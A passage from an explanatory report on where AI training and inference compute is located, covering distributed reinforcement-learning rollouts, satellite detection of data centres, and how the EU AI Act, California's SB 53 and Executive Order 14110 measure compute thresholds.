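Martin and Dogar also used the spare capacity elsewhere to speed up speculative decoding. They ran the large model in one data centre and the draft model in another, so the draft model could guess ahead while the large model checked earlier guesses. After a wrong guess, useful guesses don't arrive again for a full round trip, so the first data centre runs its own copy of the draft model to cover expected gaps. Between data centres on the US east coast, this moved half of the draft model's work to the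 second data centre and slightly shortened the time to a full answer, but the advantage disappeared as the distance grew.

### When a nearby server matters

Distance matters when the answer is short or has to come quickly. In conversation, people usually reply within a few tenths of a second. If a voice assistant has 300 milliseconds to respond, the round trip to a server 3,000 km away takes a tenth of that time, and the round trip to one 10,000 km away takes a third. Code completion, which suggests the next few words while a programmer types, has a similarly tight limit.

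When an agent makes a chain of calls, how much network delay matters depends on how long each call takes. A hundred calls in a row to a server 3,000 km away add three seconds in total, which is negligible if the agent spends a second or more generating each reply. But if each call returns only ten tokens, the same three seconds more than double the total time. An operator can avoid this by running the agent's program next to the model, so that only the final result travels to the user.

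Robots and vehicles have stricter requirements. A car travelling at 108 km/h covers 90 cm in 30 milliseconds, and losing the connection is worse than a delay. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that interference and movement cause sudden delays and lost data on wireless connections. Putting servers at mobile base stations shortens the distance data has to travel, but the data still has to cross the radio link. Anything that controls brakes or balance therefore has to run on the machine itself, though a distant model can still help with slower decisions such as planning a route.

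### Other reasons for choosing a location

Companies also spread inference out for reasons that have nothing to do with delay, and these often point to different places.

**Law** can require data to stay in a country or on a company's own premises. *推理时代，中国算力的机会在哪里* (冀, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives finance and government as examples. A rule that data must stay in the country may allow a server thousands of kilometres away, but it excludes one just across the border.

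**Reliability** requires sites far enough apart that they won't fail together. Mughees and colleagues report that in July 2026 a fault on a single power line in Northern Virginia led data centres to disconnect more than 3 gigawatts of demand from the grid. In a similar event two years earlier, the facilities switched to backup power. Two data centres in the same area can therefore lose their grid supply at the same time, even if they have different owners.

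**Power** is a reason to run inference where electricity is cheap or clean. Mughees and colleagues note that operators generally can't postpone a user's request until electricity is more plentiful. But they can send it elsewhere. *Dissecting the Carbon-SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving* models this choice by weighing each local grid's carbon emissions against the delay. Work that nobody is waiting for, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight, can go wherever power costs least.

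**The supply of chips** also limits where inference can run. Martin and Dogar write that cloud companies usually install the newest GPUs in only a few regions at first, so the largest models are available in fewer places than small ones.

### Where companies run inference today

Frontier inference is less spread out than the technology allows. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their chips from cloud companies, and much of this capacity is on very large campuses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana had the equivalent of 470,000 H100s at the end of 2025, or about 40% of the computing capacity Anthropic used. An Amazon site in Mississippi, with the equivalent of another 200,000 H100s, probably serves Anthropic too. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes how much of its inference runs at each site.

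*AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (Huang, Deb and Zareipour, 2026) says that operators commonly build an AI data centre for either training or inference. The largest sites don't always fit this division, because companies also serve users from sites that can train large models.

Cloud companies also offer the models in their regional data centres. Amazon's service, Bedrock, operates in 30 regions. When Martin and Dogar mapped it, only three regions offered Claude Opus 4.1, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, while the smaller Haiku was more widely available. Epoch AI estimates that Claude models on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft took up roughly 10% of Anthropic's computing in 2025. It also estimates that the capacity Microsoft itself used to serve OpenAI models was no more than about a quarter of the capacity OpenAI used.

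Phones and laptops run small models, which respond without a network and keep the user's data on the device. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* notes that these models are typically weaker than the best ones in the cloud. Kimi K3's parameters alone would fill the memory of about a hundred laptops with 16 gigabytes each, so a model of that size can't run on such devices unless developers shrink it drastically.

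### How much AI computing goes to inference?

Estimates of the share of AI computing used for inference differ partly because they measure different things. The most useful estimates for frontier AI come from individual companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) concludes from reported figures that OpenAI split its computing about equally between inference and research and development (R&D) in 2025. In 2024, OpenAI used more of its computing for R&D than for inference.

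Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic come from press reports from late 2025. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training that year. It had revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, which suggests that serving customers cost about $2.7 billion.

| What the estimate covers | Year | Inference's share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing | 2025 | About 50% |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 2025 | About 40% |
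| AI computing worldwide, according to McKinsey | 2025 | 47% |
| McKinsey's forecast | 2030 | About 60% |

The McKinsey figures, which 冀 cites, correspond to 21 gigawatts of data-centre capacity for inference in 2025 and 93 gigawatts in 2030. They cover far more than the leading AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, so how they divide their chips is weak evidence of how the total is divided.

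Higher figures are common but less reliable or less relevant. *Inference drives two-thirds of AI workloads, changing chip deployment* (Knight, 2026) reports a share of two-thirds, but that figure comes from Positron AI, which sells inference servers. Huang and colleagues cite an estimate that inference can account for up to 90% of the energy a model uses over its lifetime. That may be true of a popular model, but it leaves out the experiments and models that never reached users.

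Large training runs use only part of the computing that doesn't serve users. Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for less than half of the R&D computing spending at each of three companies: OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to experiments and other research. OpenAI's figure is for 2024, but if the same was true in 2025, when R&D took about half of its computing, final training runs used less than a quarter of its total computing. Some of the computing in those runs was also inference, in the form of rollouts.

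## Does reinforcement learning blur the line between training and inference?

In pretraining, a model learns from data that the developer prepared in advance. In reinforcement learning, it learns from its own attempts at tasks, so the developer has to run the model and train it during the same stage. Only part of that work needs a cluster with a fast network.

### One cycle, step by step

INTELLECT-2 is a model with 32 billion parameters that Prime Intellect trained on maths and programming problems. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe a cycle with four steps:

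1. Inference chips take 256 problems and write 16 solutions to each, which makes 4,096 rollouts.
2. A program scores every rollout. It checks a maths answer against the known solution or runs tests on a piece of code, and gives 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. The training cluster updates the parameters to make the better rollouts more likely.
4. The cluster sends the new parameters to the inference chips, which start on the next problems.

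The update depends on how each rollout compares with the others for the same problem. In its simplest form,

advantage = score − average score of the group

If 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct one has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The training cluster runs forward and backward passes on the rollouts, as in pretraining. The resulting gradient raises the probability of the tokens in the correct solutions and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns almost nothing. Prime Intellect discarded such groups and generated more until it had a full batch.

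The first step is ordinary inference, so replicas in different places can share it. Scoring often needs only ordinary processors, although some developers have a second model judge the results. *Thomson* (2026) reports that 32 GPUs ran such a judge throughout each stage of reinforcement learning. Coding agents also need environments to run their code in. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, gives each environment its own virtual machine and can run hundreds of thousands of them in one cluster, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

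The update is the step that needs tightly linked chips. *LoongSage* (2026) points out that rollouts vary in length and may pause to use tools, while the chips that compute the update must work in lockstep. Developers therefore often run the two jobs on separate groups of chips.

### How much of the work is inference?

Generating a token takes a third as much arithmetic as training on it, so if a developer used every rollout once, generation would account for a quarter of the arithmetic. Generation takes a larger share of the time because memory limits its speed. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning.

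*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) measured generation at 49% of the time in each cycle for a model with 32 billion parameters on 16 chips, and at 58% when the answers were longer. Inference can take a larger share in larger systems. The one in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) had up to 1,920 GPUs for training and 8,576 for inference.

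Jaghouar and colleagues report that INTELLECT-2 used 4 to 4.5 times as much compute for inference as for training. They expect the ratio to rise because harder problems produce more failed attempts for every useful one. But discarded attempts would explain a ratio of four only if Prime Intellect had trained on only about one in twelve attempts. The figure may therefore partly reflect the capacity of chips that were not running at full speed.

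### Learning from a slightly older model

In synchronous reinforcement learning, the inference chips wait for the new parameters and the training cluster waits for the new rollouts. Asynchronous training removes most of this waiting. While the cluster computes an update, the inference chips keep generating with the parameters they have, so each update uses rollouts from a slightly older version of the model. Epoch AI puts the usual lag at two to five steps.

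This gives distant sites time to download the parameters. Their chips stay useful as long as

download time + time to generate and check a batch ≤ permitted lag × time per step

INTELLECT-2 permitted a lag of two steps. Sending out the parameters took 14 minutes on average, and a full batch of checked rollouts was ready 22 minutes later, for a total of 36 minutes. Each training step also took about 22 minutes, so this fitted within the roughly 44 minutes that two steps took. In a second run with longer answers, the total was 43 minutes and two steps took 42, so the training cluster still had almost no idle time.

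How much lag a model tolerates is less clear. Jaghouar and colleagues found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned equally well from rollouts up to four steps old. Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *AuroraRL* that a lag of several steps harms quality, and their system allows only one step. Cursor also tries to keep the lag short. Its inference chips can switch to new parameters mid-rollout, so at least the later tokens come from a newer model.

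### INTELLECT-2's volunteers

Anyone with suitable hardware could generate rollouts for INTELLECT-2, and Epoch AI counts more than 800 participating nodes. Prime Intellect kept the parameter updates on a cluster it trusted.

Prime Intellect couldn't trust the volunteers in the same way, since they might save money by running a smaller model. The volunteers' software therefore recorded a fingerprint of the model's internal results every 32 tokens. A trusted machine then processed some of the finished texts again and compared the fingerprints. Checking is up to 100 times faster than generating because it needs only prefill, which processes a text's tokens in parallel instead of one at a time. Prime Intellect rejected work that failed the check and expelled the contributor.

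The experiments lasted two weeks and improved the model only slightly. Its score on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, rose from 76.6 to 78.8, while its score on an instruction-following test fell from 83.4 to 81.5. The starting model, QwQ-32B, had already had extensive reinforcement learning, which left less to gain. INTELLECT-2 is therefore better evidence that the arrangement works than that it produces stronger models. Prime Intellect trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

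### What has to travel

Rollouts are small compared with the model's parameters. If all 4,096 rollouts in a batch were 10,000 tokens long, at four bytes per token, they would take up about 160 megabytes. INTELLECT-2's parameters took up 62 gigabytes, and every node had to download them for each cycle.

Later systems send only the parameters that have changed. Ruan and colleagues found that one step of reinforcement learning changed 1% to 3% of the parameters in the models they examined, including one with 72 billion parameters. This is mainly because the updates are small and the parameters are rounded. Reinforcement learning typically changes a parameter by around a millionth per step, roughly a hundredth of the change in pretraining. Inference chips usually store parameters as 16-bit numbers, and near 0.02 the neighbouring values in the common format are about 0.00012 apart, so a change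 of a millionth is lost in rounding. The training cluster keeps a more precise copy, in which small changes add up until the rounded value changes.

Sending only the changed values still gives the inference chips an exact copy of the updated parameters, so the model loses no quality. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that this cut the data sent to as little as a hundredth. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* cites measurements by the inference company Fireworks AI on a trillion-parameter model, in which the average update was 20.3 gibibytes, or about 2% of the full model.

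The table compares this with pretraining for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. It assumes 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the number that Epoch AI gives for R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained from V3.

| What each site exchanges | Data each time | Time at 10 Gb/s | Number of times | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining: 32-bit gradients, every step | 5.4 TB | 72 minutes | 235,000 | 1.3 million TB |
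| Pretraining: 4-bit changes, every 100 steps | 0.67 TB | 9 minutes | 2,350 | 1,600 TB |
| Reinforcement learning: all parameters | 1.3 TB | 18 minutes | 8,000 | 11,000 TB |
| Reinforcement learning: changed parameters only | 27 GB | 21 seconds | 8,000 | 210 TB |

Low-communication pretraining (second row) needs less traffic than reinforcement learning that sends every parameter, but each of its sites needs enough memory for training. A rollout site needs only enough memory for the parameters and its unfinished texts, and if it fails, the developer loses only the rollouts in progress.

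### Rollouts on two continents

Cursor used this approach to train Composer 2, which has 1.04 trillion parameters and is much larger than INTELLECT-2. It generated the rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe, but ran the backward pass only on the training cluster. After every step, the training cluster uploaded the changed parameter values, a few gigabytes in all, to ordinary cloud storage. Each inference cluster downloaded them and rebuilt the model, with no direct connection to the training cluster. Training continued even when some inference clusters or virtual machines failed.

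Ruan and colleagues measured how much distance slows reinforcement learning, though only with models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. Their system generated rollouts in up to four regions across North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific, and its speed came within 9% of that of an ideal system in one data centre. Without the system's savings in data transfer, sending an 8-billion-parameter model over a 1 Gb/s link would take 128 seconds, while generating a batch took 45 seconds.

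Many developers still run both the training and inference parts of reinforcement learning at one site, which is simpler if the site has enough chips. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a single cluster with a small group of servers for training and a larger group for inference.

### How much training compute goes to reinforcement learning?

In a 2025 article written with staff from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI says that pretraining used to account for 90% to 99% of training compute. It estimates that reinforcement learning for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain the model o1 was probably based on. For R1-Zero, the share was a fifth. At the time, reinforcement learning compute was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining compute. That growth has to slow once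 reinforcement learning takes up a large share of a developer's chips.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* says that post-training, the stages after pretraining, used more compute than pretraining the base model. This one case doesn't show what share of compute post-training typically takes at the frontier, where pretraining runs are much larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes post-training as only "moderately compute-intensive".

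*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of a fixed amount of compute to use for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. Frontier models are more than a thousand times larger, so the upward trend is more informative than the percentages. None of these figures gives the share for the leading companies' current models.

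Synthetic data, which is training data written by another model, adds more inference to the training process. Epoch AI estimates that generating the data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining the model, though Epoch calls phi-4 an extreme case. Moonshot also had models create practice environments for Kimi K2, with tools, tasks and scoring rules.

Synthetic training data is even easier to generate away from the training cluster than rollouts are, because a developer can generate it months before training starts, with a different model on someone else's chips. Microsoft, for example, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate training data for phi-4. Such requests could look like any other large customer's to the company running the chips. Rules differ on whether this computation counts towards a model's training compute.

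### The same chips for users and for training

Generating rollouts and serving users are both inference, so the same chips and much of the same software can do both. *ROSE* (2026) proposes borrowing chips from a company's serving clusters when those clusters are not busy. The clusters are often in other data centres, connected by links of 10 to 200 Gb/s, which is fast enough to deliver the changed parameters.

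Several companies already use spare chips for rollouts. According to *PEARL* (2026), DeepSeek generated rollouts for V4 with a service that releases its chips when more urgent work arrives, and Moonshot and Prime Intellect expand rollout generation onto idle servers. Training chips can also generate rollouts after they finish an update, while they wait for the next batch.

Adding inference chips speeds up generation only up to a point, because each rollout must still be generated one token at a time. In *PEARL*'s test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the final increase to 32 inference chips shortened generation by only a further 8.9%.

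Cursor trains on its users' sessions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company collects billions of tokens from these sessions and turns users' reactions into scores, for example by checking whether they keep the model's edits. It then updates the model, tests it and releases the new version, as often as every five hours. There is no separate rollout stage to find, because the same computation answers a user and produces training data. That computation becomes part of training only when Cursor uses the result in an update.

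Pretraining can share chips with serving too, but the evidence comes from much smaller tests. Twelftree, Lemphers and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Sync Is Safe*, describe a pool of chips at the Australian company Maincode that runs both pretraining experiments and inference. They used DiLoCo to train a model with 135 million parameters on a single server, and timed the exchanges to avoid bursts of user requests. With this timing, 5.1% of answers came too late, compared with 6.5% when the exchanges happened at random times.

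### What stays in one place

Suppose four-fifths of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to rollouts, as with INTELLECT-2. If reinforcement learning takes a fifth as much compute as pretraining, as with R1-Zero, a developer could move about 13% of total training compute to serving sites. If the two stages take equal amounts, the share rises to 40%. The rest, pretraining and the parameter updates, would still need tightly linked chips unless the developer also used low-communication training.

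However, the pretraining may have happened long before, and at another company. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot, and Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B. Cursor did some further pretraining, but neither company needed a site large enough to pretrain its model from scratch.

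## Why is a large training site easy to see, and what do current rules measure?

Pretraining still takes thousands of closely linked chips, and chips are easier to track than anything else that goes into a model. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and it is hard to control who uses them once they are published. A chip is a physical object that only one user can use at a time. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, therefore argue that governments should regulate AI partly through computing power, or compute. They name four properties that make this feasible, but only the first really depends on having the chips at one large site.

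| Property | Why compute has it | Does it depend on one large site? |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable | A big cluster needs a big building, a lot of power and heavy cooling | Yes |
| Excludable | Whoever holds a chip can cut off its users | No, though more sites can mean more owners to deal with |
| Quantifiable | Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed | No for counting chips, partly for adding up what one training run used |
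| Made by few suppliers | A handful of companies control key steps in production | No |

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that decentralised training across many data centres could make AI development harder to detect, which would weaken the first property. So far, though, the largest sites have become easier to see. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues wrote that AI supercomputers used up to dozens of megawatts, whereas Amazon's New Carlisle site now has more than a thousand.

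Excludability depends on who owns the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. A regulator who wanted to deny somebody a large cluster would therefore have to deal with only a few companies, even if their chips were in hundreds of buildings.

"Quantifiable" can refer to the capacity of the hardware or to the amount of compute used to train a particular model. Capacity can be calculated from the number of chips and their data sheets. Measuring training compute also requires knowing how long the chips worked on the model and how efficiently, and Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024 that there was no fully standardised method for doing this.

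Governments could count chips in the supply chain before they reach any site. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) adds that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. A government with access to the factories' records could find out how many chips exist and who bought them, but it would still have to find out where they went and how they were being used.

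### What outsiders can find

Epoch AI maintains the most detailed public database of AI data centres, and its *Methodology* explains how it finds them. The search usually starts with a news report, a company announcement or another database. In one case, the researchers knew only that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land, found large buildings on it and recognised them as Amazon's because they resembled the company's buildings in Indiana.

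Warehouses and factories can look much like data centres from above. Epoch AI tells them apart by a combination of three features:

- cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, usually rectangular units with fans on top
- rows of backup generators, which mostly run on diesel and may have visible exhaust stacks
- an electrical substation nearby

The cooling equipment also gives an estimate of the site's size. Epoch AI has fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which predicts a unit's capacity from features such as the number and diameter of its fans. It then calculates

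power for computing equipment = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

number of chips = power for computing equipment / (power per chip × overhead for the rest of the equipment)

At one of Google's buildings in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Using the model, they estimated the towers' cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. The cooling water flow listed in a permit for the site implies a capacity of about 212 megawatts.

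Most estimates are less exact. The product specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity could be half or twice the model's estimate. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its estimates ranged from 77% to 118% of that figure. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI first calculated 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

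The number of chips is harder to establish than the power. Epoch AI usually doesn't know which chips a building contains, so it infers the type from what the company had bought by the previous quarter.

Permit applications fill some of the gaps. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American data centres normally need an air quality permit, and the application lists the number of generators and their capacity. Some applications also include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned. They can reveal a site before there is anything to photograph. But companies change their plans, and many local governments, especially outside the United States, don't post these documents online.

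A site's electricity use is another clue. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a data centre draws a high and fairly steady load day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. An investigator would need the utility's records to see this and would have to rule out other steady loads, such as cryptocurrency mines. The United States has at least 137 of these mines, with an estimated combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts.

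Some buildings lack the usual signs. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images. Other groups may therefore find it hard to repeat the work.

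### How small a site can satellites find?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for about 10,000 H100s. Cooling towers and large water-cooled plants become economic at around that size, and they look out of place beside a building that needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A one-megawatt site can instead use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels.

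The evidence for the limit comes from a single test of a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program identified every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all the smaller ones, but the sample included only four of those. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also say that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape detection if its owner actively hides it. Sastry and colleagues mention underground halls and other industrial buildings as possible hiding places, though in 2024 they knew of no AI supercomputer underground.

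A limit in megawatts allows more computing as chips become more efficient. According to Epoch AI's current figures, Microsoft's site near Atlanta has 769,000 H100-equivalents on 636 megawatts. At that ratio, 10 megawatts would power about 12,000.

DeepSeek-V3 shows how much a developer can do below the limit. According to Sastry and colleagues, a server with eight H100s uses 10.2 kilowatts. At that rate, the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to pretrain the model would have drawn about 2.6 megawatts. The chips might well have gone unnoticed in a building of their own.

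### How many chips have outsiders located?

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located sites holding about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The 15% figure is out of date and appears to come from November 2025, when Epoch AI launched its database with 13 American sites that held about 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of global AI compute (90% confidence interval: 30% to 79%). The database now has 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing equipment.

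SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis now has the most computing capacity in Epoch AI's list, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, but New Carlisle is still the largest by power. Most of the sites are American, but the methods also work elsewhere. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a study of Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI estimates that the site has only 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

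The figures for ownership are higher. Koopmanschap and Barten say Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI inferred this from financial data rather than by following the chips from the factory to the buyer. According to the *Methodology* for its ownership data, it starts with NVIDIA's statements about how much of its revenue comes from its largest customers, then divides that revenue among the companies using analysts' estimates and the companies' own capital spending. This gives a good idea of how many chips Microsoft owns, but doesn't show where they are.

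The remaining 4.5 million chips include 1.1 million in China and 3.4 million with smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. The limit isn't very reassuring, because the largest known sites have about a million chips each.

Outsiders may know where a site is and who owns it but not what it is used for. Epoch AI notes that the buildings at a site may not share a network, and that AI companies' contracts to rent capacity are often secret. Sastry and colleagues conclude that finding a data centre isn't enough to identify the models on it, and that the owner would have to monitor and report how customers use the computers. Whether outsiders could learn this from a site's power use or network traffic is a separate question.

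A major training run can take up only a small part of one of the largest sites. At 30% of peak 8-bit speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days needs about 20,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than 2% of Colossus 2.

### Rules about the model

The main laws on advanced AI apply to models, regardless of the facility where they were trained. They set a compute threshold, and the developer has to work out whether its model exceeds it.

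Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It then has to evaluate the model, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

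California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Developers of models above that threshold must publish information about each new one and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

Neither law mentions where the training takes place. If a developer spreads a training run over five data centres, it has to add up the compute from all five. In principle, this prevents the simplest form of evasion, but a regulator would need to know about every site to check the total.

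Rollouts are harder to classify. Recital 111 of the AI Act, which explains how to read the threshold, includes all activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before its release, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Rollouts in reinforcement learning clearly fit that description, although the recital doesn't name them. SB 53 names reinforcement learning but doesn't mention synthetic data. In California, two developers who used the same amount of computation could therefore arrive at different totals if one had its model practise on tasks and the other had an older model write examples in advance.

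Both laws are harder to apply to Cursor's practice of training on its users' sessions. The European recital covers activities before release, but these sessions happen afterwards. SB 53 counts the compute for later reinforcement learning but doesn't specify whether that includes generating answers that customers had asked for anyway.

Both laws also address companies that build on another company's model. SB 53 adds the compute used for any later changes to that of the original training run. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its new provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

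### A rule about the cluster

The clearest example of a rule about hardware was President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. It required the Commerce Department to collect reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and, separately, on large computing clusters. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

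Until the department set its own definition, section 4.2(b) of the order applied to any cluster that met three conditions:

1. Its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter".
2. Data-centre networking of more than 100 Gb/s connected them "transitively", so two machines counted as connected if a chain of such links ran between them.
3. It had a theoretical maximum speed of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

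The third condition corresponds to about 50,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic or 100,000 in 16-bit arithmetic, and the order didn't specify which to use. Either way, the threshold was at least five times the size at which satellite detection is thought to become reliable, so most of the clusters it covered would have been visible anyway. A report would have added the owner's name and the cluster's exact capacity, but not its purpose. A site that only served users also had to be reported if it met the conditions.

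The network condition excluded ordinary server halls but almost no modern AI clusters. In 2024, each of DeepSeek's chips had a 400 Gb/s link. That September, the Commerce Department proposed raising the threshold to 300 Gb/s but never finalized the rule.

Co-location mattered more, because Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and near Atlanta would have counted as two clusters however fast the fibre between them. This would have made little practical difference for large companies. Even the smallest of the 23 sites in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design is well above the threshold, so the owner would have had to report all 23, but would not have had to disclose that they worked as a single machine.

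A somewhat smaller operator with four sites of 40,000 H100s each could have avoided reporting altogether. Each site would have been below the threshold in 8-bit arithmetic, although their combined capacity was more than three times the threshold. The order also didn't define "a single datacenter", which matters because Meta's largest clusters span several buildings. Sastry and colleagues use "cluster" more broadly, for any compute that works as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. By that definition, the four sites would have been one cluster whenever they trained a model together.

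| Rule | What it measures | Threshold | Compute at several sites | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Total compute used to train a model | 10²⁵ FLOP | Added together | Count, on the wording of Recital 111 |
| California's SB 53 | Total compute used to train a model | 10²⁶ operations | Added together | Count as part of reinforcement learning |
| Executive Order 14110, models | Total compute used to train a model | 10²⁶ operations | Added together | Not mentioned |
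| Executive Order 14110, clusters | Peak speed of the machines in one data centre | 10²⁰ operations per second | Each site assessed separately | Make no difference |

A cluster rule takes effect before training starts and doesn't depend on what the owner says about a model, but a regulator can't use it to find out which models were trained there. Sastry and colleagues suggest using the two kinds of measurement together. For example, if a company declares a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a regulator can check whether its reported hardware could have done that much work in the time the run took.

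### Do the thresholds miss capable models?

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations in training. Outsiders had usually overestimated these figures. AI companies normally keep them secret, so regulators and researchers often have only outside estimates.

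*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish has clarified that the numbers include the stages after pretraining, so leaving out reinforcement learning doesn't explain why they are low. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of its models, so the strongest may still have used more than 10²⁶.

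McCandlish concludes that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs is too high to use alone. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes McCandlish as saying that an incident involving Hugging Face fell outside regulation because of this threshold. Anthropic supported the threshold in SB 53 as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

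Defenders of compute thresholds have never claimed that they measure danger. Sastry and colleagues (2024) call training compute "only a high-level proxy" for what a model can do, and warn that governments will have to adjust the thresholds as algorithms improve. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends them as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. A developer can estimate the compute at almost no cost before training begins, when there is no model to test. Tests of the finished model can then be used to decide what safeguards it needs.

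Under the AI Act, a provider can argue that a model above the compute threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. SB 53 has no comparable way to cover a capable model that falls below its compute threshold.

The reply is convincing about false alarms, since a closer look can clear a harmless model. It is weaker against Anthropic's disclosure, which concerns models that never reach the second stage. Regulators need either a finer filter or another way to notice such models. Kaplan discusses one candidate, pretraining loss, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed as a basis for limits that AI companies could adopt. Unlike a FLOP count, pretraining loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. But it does not reflect reinforcement learning, which now contributes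 much of what models can do.

Lowering the threshold also has opponents. A law Anthropic drafted for the US Congress would treat models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects that this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, including start-ups far from the frontier.

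A lower threshold also covers training runs at smaller sites, which are harder for outsiders to see. The table shows the hardware needed to complete a training run in 100 days at 30% of peak 8-bit speed, assuming one megawatt per 1,000 H100-equivalents and a site used only for that run.

| Training run | H100-equivalents | Power | Above the satellite limit of 10 MW? | Above the order's cluster threshold? |
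|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,000 | 2 MW | No | No |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 20,000 | 20 MW | Yes | No |
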